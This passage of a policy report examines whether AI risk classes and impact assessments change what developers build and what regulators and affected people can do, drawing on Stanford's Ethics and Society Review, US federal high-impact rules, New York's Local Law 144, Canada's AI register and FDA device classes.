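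Another problem with a rule based on averages is that it treats reversible and irreversible losses alike. One hundred losses of 1,000 have the same expected value as a 1% chance of losing 10 million, even if the small losses fall on rejected job applicants, whom an employer can compensate, and the large one is a mass poisoning, which nobody can reverse. Waiting for better information has extra value when a launch cannot be undone. One alternative is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. That protects against catastrophe but ignores probability, so it could rule out a valuable system because of a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.

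Caputo and colleagues instead propose that a developer should not deploy a model if safeguards cannot bring its risk down to an acceptable level. They concede that severity is hard to estimate for some of the worst risks, such as losing control of an AI system. For these risks, they would define tiers by scenario, with the full scenario as the top tier and a partial version of it as a lower one.

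## Whether assessments change what developers build

The best-documented attempt to make AI projects change course after an early assessment is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. In 2020 Stanford began withholding some AI research grants until the researchers had described the harms their project might cause and a panel had reviewed the description. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the review, reported on its first year in *ESR*.

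### How Stanford's review works

American universities already have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team that trains a model on existing data may therefore get no ethical review at all. Stanford's process is meant to fill that gap:

1. Researchers attach a statement of a page or more to their grant application. They describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then the design decisions they are making to reduce those risks.
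2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and picks those it would like to fund.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. The panel either clears a project, with comments, or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The panel makes a recommendation. The funding programme has the final say and releases the money.

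The organisers added the requirement for design decisions after seeing early statements in which researchers named a risk and argued that it was unlikely. The researchers may have been right, but they did not change their projects as a result.

### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small seed grants. It sent back all the large ones and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so any effect on the projects came from negotiation.

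| What Bernstein and colleagues counted | Result | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that went through the review | 41 | Someone did an assessment |
| Seed proposals for which the panel raised a risk the researchers had not | 26 of 35 | The assessment listed more risks |
| Survey respondents who felt the review had influenced their design | 58% | The assessment changed a decision (self-reported) |
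| Interviewees who named a concrete change | 4 of 16 | The assessment changed a decision (self-reported, with details) |
| Harm avoided | Not measured | None |

The 58% figure is rough. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects replied, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects whose researchers did not reply, the share of all 35 projects would be about 38%.

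The interviews are more informative because people had to say what they had changed. One engineer working on sensors in buildings made privacy the main research question, with buildings as one application. Another interviewee changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more could not name a change because their research had hardly begun, but they expected the review to influence it. If all six were right, the share would be 10 of 16, or 63%, which is close to the survey figure. The survey figure may therefore include intended changes as well as those already made.

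Nobody recorded the projects' plans before the researchers knew about the review, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. A few researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review, and they were probably more willing than most to change their plans.

The changes also differed in how much protection they offered. A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, which makes it harder to use them as replacements for teachers. A team developing workplace stress sensors promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. This may influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from buying a version without them. Both count as changed decisions, although the second does much less to prevent the harm that worried the panel.

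Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Reviewers or researchers had raised bias as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The institute gave no comparable count of projects that changed.

In one example, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the sample risks on the form that somebody could use it to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted more, so the researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. The panel's organisers then developed a framework for handling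 misuse of AI in biomedicine. The assessment clearly led to further work, though the example does not include what happened to the algorithm.

### Pilots outside the university

Britain's National Health Service planned to tie access to data to an impact assessment, much as Stanford does with funding. The *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes the process for developers who want medical images from a proposed national platform. Developers would first work through possible harms themselves and then take part in a workshop. After a decision on data access, the assessment would be published and later updated. According to techUK's *Event round-up*, the designers based the process on existing literature and 20 interviews.

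The NHS AI Lab's undated page *Governing the use of data for AI* describes a trial of the assessment for collections such as a database of Covid-19 chest scans. The trial's results do not seem to have been published. The Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* covers the whole £170 million programme, so a good overall result could not be credited to the assessment. The NHS work is useful as a design, but so far it provides no evidence that a developer built anything differently.

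Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a third-party assessment on two real systems. Assessors interview everyone from managers to users, examine documents and rate each stage of the project against good practice. The first system, a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, had already been shut down. Its designers had not properly consulted the employees meant to use it, and one of them described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, was still in testing. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way to find out.

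Both findings are about listing problems. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment at the idea stage would have made the first failure cheaper. That is plausible, but managers had pushed for the project partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and they might have continued despite a critical report.

A report also has to reach the people who make decisions. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 people either a full assessment report or a short card with the main risks and benefits, and asked them to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This suggests that a shorter format can improve the advice a decision-maker receives, but the participants had no product to change, so the study did not test whether the card affects what developers build.

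### What companies disclose

Companies carry out many reviews privately, so outsiders mostly see the results companies choose to publish. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

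That gap probably exaggerates the difference in diligence. An outside team publishes on bias because it has studied bias, whereas a developer's report scores zero for every topic it omits. This does not so easily explain the decline in developers' own reporting. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the sample, and reporting on environmental impact fell across the industry after 2023.

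Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, the main obstacle is that many evaluations never take place, so there are no results that could change a design.

The clearest company evidence that assessments change decisions is OpenAI's own accounts of the two model delays that its board's safety committee requested and of the pause in work on Astra. These cases show that an internal assessment can delay a valuable product, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require knowing how many reviews changed nothing.

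### The opinions of 76 experts

Where measurements are missing, researchers can ask people who know the field. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. Risk assessment before deployment was among the three best-rated measures, together with incident reporting and outside audits. The experts also rated assessment before development, which is closer to early classification:

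| Risk | Agreed that assessment before development would work | Agreed that assessment before deployment would work |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 61% | 82% |
| Damage to democratic processes | 55% | 70% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 66% | 86% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 53% | 78% |

A majority supported the earlier assessment for every risk, but by much smaller margins. The survey's first column of figures is the relevant one to cite in favour of assessing AI ideas before anyone builds them.

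Both columns show experts' predictions, not measured outcomes. The experts could have given the same answers even if assessments had never prevented any harm. Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. These assumptions exclude the most likely reasons for failure. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where they might have seen what happens to an assessment after it is filed.

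The survey is still useful for choosing what to test first. Experts who disagree about much else in AI mostly expect assessments before deployment to help, and 99% considered them technically feasible. But agreement that a measure would be effective doesn't show how much harm it would prevent, which a regulator needs to know to compare its benefit with its cost.

### Usability tests in place of tests of effect

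Developers can choose from hundreds of checklists, workshop guides and software packages for responsible AI. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications on evaluations of 27 of these tools. Most evaluators tested usability, meaning how easily people can use a tool. Only four of the publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the intended change.

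Evaluators typically gave a practitioner a public dataset, watched them use the tool alone and asked about the experience afterwards. This can reveal a confusing screen, but it leaves out most of what determines whether a product changes. A practitioner who finds it easy to document a dataset in a test may later fail to get a manager's permission to spend time on it. Participants in one study were told to imagine that they made their team's decisions, so the study could not show whether they would have got that permission.

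Usability can conflict with effectiveness. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt people's habits and make them think about who might be harmed, yet evaluators often judged the tools by how smoothly they fitted into existing work. A quick form that raises no difficult questions would do well by that measure.

Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field, and they could not include evaluations that companies keep private. They collected their sample in late 2022, but the problem persists. Kim and colleagues cite a more recent review in which about two-thirds of such tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

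### Why incident counts mislead

Counting incidents instead of relying on opinions can still give the wrong answer about whether high-risk classification works. People classify systems as high-risk because they are dangerous, and then watch them more closely. This can skew comparisons of harm before and after classification, and between high-risk and low-risk systems.

In this invented example, each column covers 100 hiring tools, and the duties that come with the high class prevent half of the harm:

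| | High class, before the duties | High class, after the duties | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Share that somebody reports | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **4** | **8** | **1** |

Recorded incidents double even though harm halves, because providers now have to monitor their tools and report what goes wrong. After the duties begin, the high-risk class also has eight times as many recorded incidents as the low-risk class. A critic could wrongly conclude from either comparison that the scheme had failed. The count could also make the scheme look better than it is if companies responded to the duties by hiding problems, since recorded incidents would fall while harm stayed the same.

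Researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same kind of system without the assessment, and to measure harm in the same way for systems with and without an assessment. For a hiring tool, they could send matched fictional applications to every employer in the study instead of relying on complaints.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Random assignment is the most direct way to test whether assessments change what developers build. Kim and colleagues write that a true test of their method would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time, compares them with others that use a different method or none, and checks whether their systems improve. They leave this multi-year work to others. Stanford could run a simpler trial. It clears most seed proposals without asking for a response, so it could choose at random which of these receive the panel's comments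 and later compare how many designs changed in each group.

Such a trial could feasibly measure effects on developers' decisions, but measuring effects on harm would be much harder. Suppose 10% of projects would change their design anyway and the comments raised this to 25%. Researchers would need about 200 projects, 100 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is slightly more than Stanford reviewed in its first five years. If 10% of finished systems caused serious harm and assessment halved that share, researchers would need about 430 in each group and would have to follow all of them into use.

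When researchers cannot assign assessments at random, existing rules sometimes create useful comparisons. Berman and colleagues mention several methods from education and health research, and two of them suit AI assessment schemes.

**Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In Canada, a system that scores 51% needs a human to make the final decision and one that scores 49% does not, though the two are probably about equally risky. If people affected by the higher-scoring systems fared better, the extra duties would be a likely reason. The method fails if officials can control which side of the cut-off a system falls on, for example by reporting one more safeguard. Researchers would also need many systems near the cut-off.

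**Difference-in-differences** compares changes over time in two groups. Under the EU's rules, a city council must assess an AI hiring tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but a supermarket using the same tool does not have to. Suppose the share of qualified women who get an interview rises from 30% to 34% when councils adopt the tool, and from 28% to 29% when supermarkets do. The estimated effect of the assessment is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. This assumes that, without the assessment, the tool would have changed hiring by the same amount in both places, which is doubtful if councils also train their recruiters better.

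Berman and colleagues warn that AI tools and working practices may change during an experiment. They point out that schools also change during experiments, but education researchers have still learned a good deal about which teaching methods work.

### When reviews seem to change projects

Existing studies give some reasons to think that timing, authority, outside reviewers and staff time each matter, but they cannot separate the effects of these four factors.

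The most concrete evidence is about timing. One Stanford researcher thought the panel's concerns could have changed the project if the team had not already collected the data in question. In both of Kim and colleagues' pilots, staff had left or joined along the way, and people struggled to explain decisions made long ago. Very early review also has a drawback, since the six Stanford researchers who had barely started could not yet point to anything the review had changed.

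Authority brings in people who would not otherwise take part. All the Stanford respondents were willing to go through the review again, but among those whose proposals the panel had not sent back, 37% would do so only if required. A voluntary process would have missed them, and perhaps others who never answered the survey. It is unclear whether the power to refuse funding also led to better designs, because the panel never used it in the first year. The researchers may have changed their designs to avoid a refusal, or because they found the advice convincing.

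Reviewers from outside a project notice things its members miss. Stanford's panel raised new risks even for 18 of the 25 seed proposals that it cleared immediately. However, these reviewers were colleagues from the same university, and the organisers acknowledged that they had not yet involved the communities that the research might affect. Companies may be unwilling to accept more independent review. One expert told Kim and colleagues that no organisation they had worked with would submit to an outside assessment, partly because internal teams know the business better.

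An assessment can take little time. One Stanford engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology, to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of the panel. Most of the NeurIPS authors surveyed had spent less than that on their statements, which were often vague. But the Stanford researchers wrote theirs before the work began and knew somebody would respond, which may matter more than the time spent. Nearly all of those interviewed said they could not have taken part in a much longer process.

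### When reviews become paperwork

Older forms of ethical review give reason for caution. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that some researchers treat approval for research on people as a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before the real work. They were writing about another field and did not measure how common this attitude is. But Kim and colleagues have the same worry about AI, where a company could commission an assessment mainly to look responsible. Berman and colleagues cite research showing that firms can use impact assessments to their own advantage.

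Stanford's researchers disagreed about how to avoid this. Several wanted a more detailed form with examples and specific questions, because they found it hard to criticise their own plans starting from a blank page. One of them also worried that statements would start to look like filled-in templates. The organisers did add sample risks, and the toxicity team found its most serious problem by reading them. A template can therefore prompt real thought, at least while its questions are new to the people answering them.

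How reviewers handle the answers may matter as much as the form. The panel asked one team how it would share its findings on sea levels with nearby Indigenous communities. The team replied that communities close to an ice sheet do not necessarily see more sea level rise, and the panel accepted this. The researcher said the exchange would have become bureaucratic if the team had been forced to invent an answer.

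Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research again after it has taken place. For an AI project, a reviewer could compare the finished system with the promises in the original assessment. They could check, for example, whether the tutor still needs a teacher in the room, or whether the papers on stress sensors explain the privacy protections. Stanford planned to check its projects each year through their grant reports. The assessments record only what researchers intended, so publishing the share of promises they kept would add evidence about what they built.

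## What regulators and users can do with a risk class

Risk classes are also supposed to help people who didn't build the system. A regulator can use them to decide what to inspect, and an employer can use them to decide whether to buy a hiring tool and how closely to supervise it. A job applicant could use the tool's risk class to decide whether to object, but might never see it.

### How classes direct a regulator's time

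A risk class can save work by narrowing down which AI uses need review. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled 445 of them (12.3%) "high-impact". If each review took two working days, one person would need about 33 years to review every use, but about four to review only the high-impact ones. The label also shows where reviewers are needed. Government Executive (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445.

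This saves effort without missing much only if the dangerous uses are among the 445. The agencies chose the labels themselves, so a reviewer who looked only at the high-risk class would miss any dangerous system that an agency had labelled low-risk. Regulators therefore also need to check some of the systems declared low-risk, and they need a list of those systems. The EU will have a partial list, because providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk class must still register. It is too early to tell whether authorities will use it well, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

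The American list has gaps too. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Some agencies also don't give their uses a permanent identifier, which makes it hard to follow a system from year to year.

### The US definition and the ways around it

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025, memorandum M-25-21) defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must compare the expected benefits with the existing process and include comments from a reviewer who did not work on the system, and the person who accepts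 the risk must sign it. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI. But they could also keep a system running without all the safeguards:

- Some categories of use, such as decisions about federal employment, are presumed to be high-impact. An official can decide in writing that a particular use in such a category does not meet the definition.
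- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.
- A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies using a waiver. The waiver covers the independent review of a Los Alamos document search tool that the department had already classed as not high-impact.

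Agencies have much more often decided that a use they had presumed to be high-impact was not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 such decisions, about one for every four uses that agencies labelled high-impact. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that had been in the older high-risk categories, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses moved to a higher-risk category. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

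These totals cannot show whether the agencies were right, but a fairly small audit could. If OMB checked 30 of the 110 exempted uses, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that at most eight of the 110 were wrongly exempted.

### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 2026. Their answers and updated lists show several ways of meeting the deadline, or missing it:

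| Agency | What changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards |
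| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update |

The memorandum changed some decisions, which is more than there is evidence of for most assessment schemes. But the answers don't give a government-wide count of terminations. About 9% of all the uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired, and agencies retire software for many reasons. Relabelling is also ambiguous. A general office assistant such as Copilot may never have belonged in the high-impact class, in which case the Department of Energy corrected a classification error.

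The agencies' records were incomplete even before the deadline. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have had safeguards they didn't report, but outsiders could confirm full compliance for fewer than 15% of these uses.

The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, updated its inventory of them in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published. It also moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Updates like these leave the public with less information about a system just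 when the agency has decided that it needs less protection.

Homeland Security also retired four uses, three of them high-impact. One was a résumé screening tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had started using in January. Another was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Ending the score could matter a great deal to the people it rated, but it is unclear whether the high-impact label contributed to that decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

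In September, a new directive gave Homeland Security's chief AI officer the power to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes a critic's objection that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's annual recertification should still apply to the high-impact safeguards, but the department's own bans have no such protection.

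Small agencies may have too few people to make any of these decisions properly, and an agency can use a risk class to assign staff to the riskiest systems only if it has the staff. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared agencies' compliance plans. The General Services Administration had a team to review possible high-impact uses, while a small agency that supervises offenders was still working out its procedures.

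### Human review as a reason for a lower class

The "principal basis" test matters most when AI advises and a person decides. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that using AI to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not the principal basis for it.

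An applicant-ranking tool can be high-risk in the EU even if a person reviews its rankings, because the European Commission holds that human review does not change the tool's purpose. In a US agency, the same tool can be exempt from the high-impact safeguards if the review is genuine, because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) treats such review as changing the basis for the decision.

OPM's position has some merit. Its chief information officer said that agencies had too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact, and unnecessary assessments take time away from necessary ones. The weak point is that the position relies on officials judging "independently". In the experiment with race-biased hiring advice, people who could have overruled the AI followed its preferences up to 90% of the time. An agency could test whether its officials really judge for themselves, but the lower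 risk class removes the requirement to do so.

Independent review also takes time. An official with 300 applications to review in an eight-hour day would have about a minute and a half for each. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If a system is in a low risk class because people check its output, the agency should reconsider the class when those people leave.

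Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier federal rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would probably be more reliable, and it would cover the ranking tool. It would also cover a lot of harmless software, such as a program that finds the right form, so agencies would need a quick way to exempt those programs.

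### New York employers who decide whether the law applies

New York City leaves a similar decision to private employers. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law has no risk tiers, but covering a tool has the same effect as putting it in a high-risk class.

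For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because not every tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. The same tool is not covered if the interview gets 40%, the score gets 30%, and the employer never lets the score overrule the rest. Neither applicants nor the students who did the study could see these weights.

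The researchers call this "null compliance." Nobody can tell whether a missing report is a violation without knowing whether the law applies. The 18 reports would mean 9% compliance if half of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 90% if only 20 did.

The published audits are also hard to interpret. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but this may be because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results did not publish them. Publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the fine for not publishing. The researchers put that fine at no more than $547,500 a year.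 The law also doesn't require employers to correct a bad ratio.

When the study came out, the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the researchers knew of none. Applicants are unlikely to complain when they cannot tell whether a tool is covered. The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one. The word "potential" matters because the auditors also faced the question of which tools are covered. Still, regulators evidently find more problems by looking for them than by waiting for complaints.

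New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's annual report in March listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies were using more of them, reporting them better or both.

### Canada's register and its published assessments

Canada requires assessments and, since November 2025, has had a public register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies. By the directive's third review, departments had published only five assessments.

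Dividing the five published assessments by the 409 registered systems does not give a compliance rate. The five were counted before the government required departments to publish assessments ahead of production. Many of the 409 systems also don't need an assessment, because the directive covers only systems that make or contribute to administrative decisions. About 44% of the registered systems (some 180) were still in development, only 21.4% (about 88) used personal information, and many were tools for tasks such as translation, search or drafting.

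Counting only the systems that the public uses directly would also give the wrong denominator, because a department's internal tools can still affect people outside it. Departments used 86% of the systems internally. One of these tools highlights "essential details" for officers who decide whether employers may hire temporary foreign workers. If it leaves out an important detail, the officer may make a different decision.

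The fields that Das, Tessono and colleagues describe include each system's purpose, users, status, data sources and developer, but not its impact level. Adding the level, or the reason a system does not need one, would let anyone count the required assessments that were missing.

The register can help an auditor choose where to look first. For example, the border agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other registered system, which is a good reason to inspect it early.

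The auditor would then have to look elsewhere for most of what matters about the system's use. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that the register rarely explains how staff learn to interpret a system's output, notice its mistakes or decide when to overrule it. Some entries openly describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, but many don't mention uncertainty, and some stress accuracy and efficiency even where mistakes are likely. The entry for software that checks identity documents, for example, includes little about poor images or new kinds of fraud.

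The study examined only descriptions of the systems, so a department may train its staff well without saying so. The researchers also interpreted the entries through a particular theory of public administration and did not measure how often independent coders agreed. Their point about missing information is easy to check, however, and it matters for classification. If a system is put in a low risk class because a human makes the decision, outsiders need to know what that human sees and is allowed to do.

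### The Canadian visa triage case

Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts temporary resident visa applications from people abroad into tiers by complexity. The system automatically finds some applicants eligible but never refuses anyone. An officer still checks whether each applicant found eligible is admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility. Officers decide all other cases themselves, without seeing the system's rules or analysis.

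*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published assessment. The department's answers put the system at Level II, which means moderate, reversible effects. On the question about people's rights and freedoms, the department chose "little to no impact", explaining that the system only triages applications, automates only positive findings and follows immigration law. A system can receive both ratings because the level depends on points from the whole questionnaire.

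The model is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of explicit rules. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and praised its simple design. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The process was useful here, though mainly for people inside it. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public.

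To compare this with applicants' experience, Das, Ahmed and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They grouped the posts by topic with software, then closely read the three groups specifically on temporary visas, about 5% of the total.

In most of the posts, people are guessing. One poster's friend had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada on the way to Japan, and was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. The poster asked whether that was not enough. Others compared waiting times. One reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to over 390, while another had received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused a visa wanted them with her for the birth in November, and asked whether applying again could hurt their chances later. People in her position would find "little to no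 impact" a strange description.

But these posts cannot show that the system caused any refusal or delay. People who have had trouble with a visa are more likely to write about it, and the researchers do not present the posts as representative of public opinion. Officers make the refusals, and visa applicants faced delays and vague letters long before this kind of software. The applicants rarely mentioned algorithms. The study is still useful for comparing what an assessment covers with what worries applicants.

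The department's reasoning still has a gap, because automating only positive findings protects people from being refused by a machine but may still affect applicants who aren't approved automatically. If the system handles simple cases quickly and officers spend the time saved on complex ones, everyone may get an answer sooner. If the department assigns those officers to other work instead, applicants with complex cases could wait as long as before, or longer. Officers may also guess that an application is doubtful because it wasn't approved automatically, even without seeing the system's analysis.

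The department could test both possibilities. It could compare waiting times in each tier before and after the system's introduction. It could also send officers a random sample of applications that qualify for automatic approval, without telling them that they qualify, and count the refusals. If officers refused many of them, the system would be giving its favoured applicants a real advantage over people whose applications were only slightly different. If they refused hardly any, the claim that the system has little impact on rights would be much more convincing.

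### Who can act on a class

The people who operate a system can do much more with its risk class than the people subject to it. An employer that learns that a ranking tool is high-risk can refuse to buy it, ask the vendor for test results or train its recruiters, but a job applicant can do none of these things. Individual operators may also have little power. For example, a Canadian visa officer cannot correct an analysis that the department hides from them, although hiding it is a sensible way to protect the officer's own judgement.

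A risk class matters to the people subject to a system mainly because of the rights that come with it. OMB requires agencies to offer appeals, where appropriate, for high-impact uses. If an agency downgrades a system, the people it affects can lose that protection without knowing they had it. Even systems classed as high-impact sometimes offer no appeal. Homeland Security upgraded an airport security tool to high-impact but marked appeals as "not applicable". A critic told FedScoop that the tool could lead to somebody being detained or prevented from travelling.

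In New York, the notice mainly gives applicants a chance to withdraw, because employers don't have to offer another way to apply unless some other law requires it. Withdrawing is a poor choice for someone who needs the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

Lawyers and campaigners can do more with a published assessment than most applicants can. In the visa assessment, the department commits to having officers make every refusal and to recording overrides. A lawyer for a refused applicant could cite those commitments when requesting the officer's own reasons or the override records. Immigration lawyers have already scrutinised another of the department's tools, a spreadsheet-based program called Chinook that summarises applications, and objected that officers using it sent out generic refusals. The department also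 consulted immigration lawyers about the triage system. But somebody refused a visa for a four-hour layover is unlikely to hire a lawyer, so this help will mostly reach people with more money or more at stake.

A clearer document would help some people directly. The impact assessment card that Bogucka and colleagues tested shows a system's purpose and EU risk class at the top, followed by its benefits, its risks, what the developer has done about them and, at the bottom, where to report a problem. The researchers designed the card with 12 people in three focus groups. In their email experiment, it had an advantage over a full report for AI developers, compliance experts and a sample of the public matched to the US population by age, sex and race. The members of the public liked the card most.

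The experiment does not show what the risk class itself contributed, because the card also contained everything else a reader needed to write the email. A third group given only the system's name, purpose and class would have helped separate the effect of the class from that of the other information. I suspect this group would have done badly, since the label "high-risk" contains no argument for or against a particular system.

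The task also suited operators better than people subject to a system, because participants advised on whether to adopt a proposed system, as a compliance expert might at work. A rejected applicant needs to know whether AI was involved, whom to contact and what they can ask for. Researchers could test whether the card helps with this by giving people a rejection letter with either the card or the full report, and counting how many find the answers.

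## Where harms have been counted: medical devices, environmental and privacy assessment

For most AI systems, nobody can yet compare the risk class with the harm that followed. Older fields allow at least part of that comparison. The United States has sorted medical devices into risk classes since 1976, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes their recalls. Developers of mines, roads and wind farms have had to forecast environmental damage for decades, so researchers can check old forecasts against finished projects. Privacy assessments have spread since the mid-1990s. Medical devices are by far the best documented of the three, and they include more than a thousand AI products.

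### Device classes and the review each requires

The FDA assigns a class to a type of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and every product of that type inherits it. The class largely determines what a manufacturer must prove before selling the product:

| Class | Examples | Usual route to market | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors | Registration, usually without review | Usually nothing about the individual product |
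| II (moderate risk) | Powered wheelchairs | 510(k) clearance | The product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
| III (high risk) | Implantable pacemakers | Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, based on clinical evidence |

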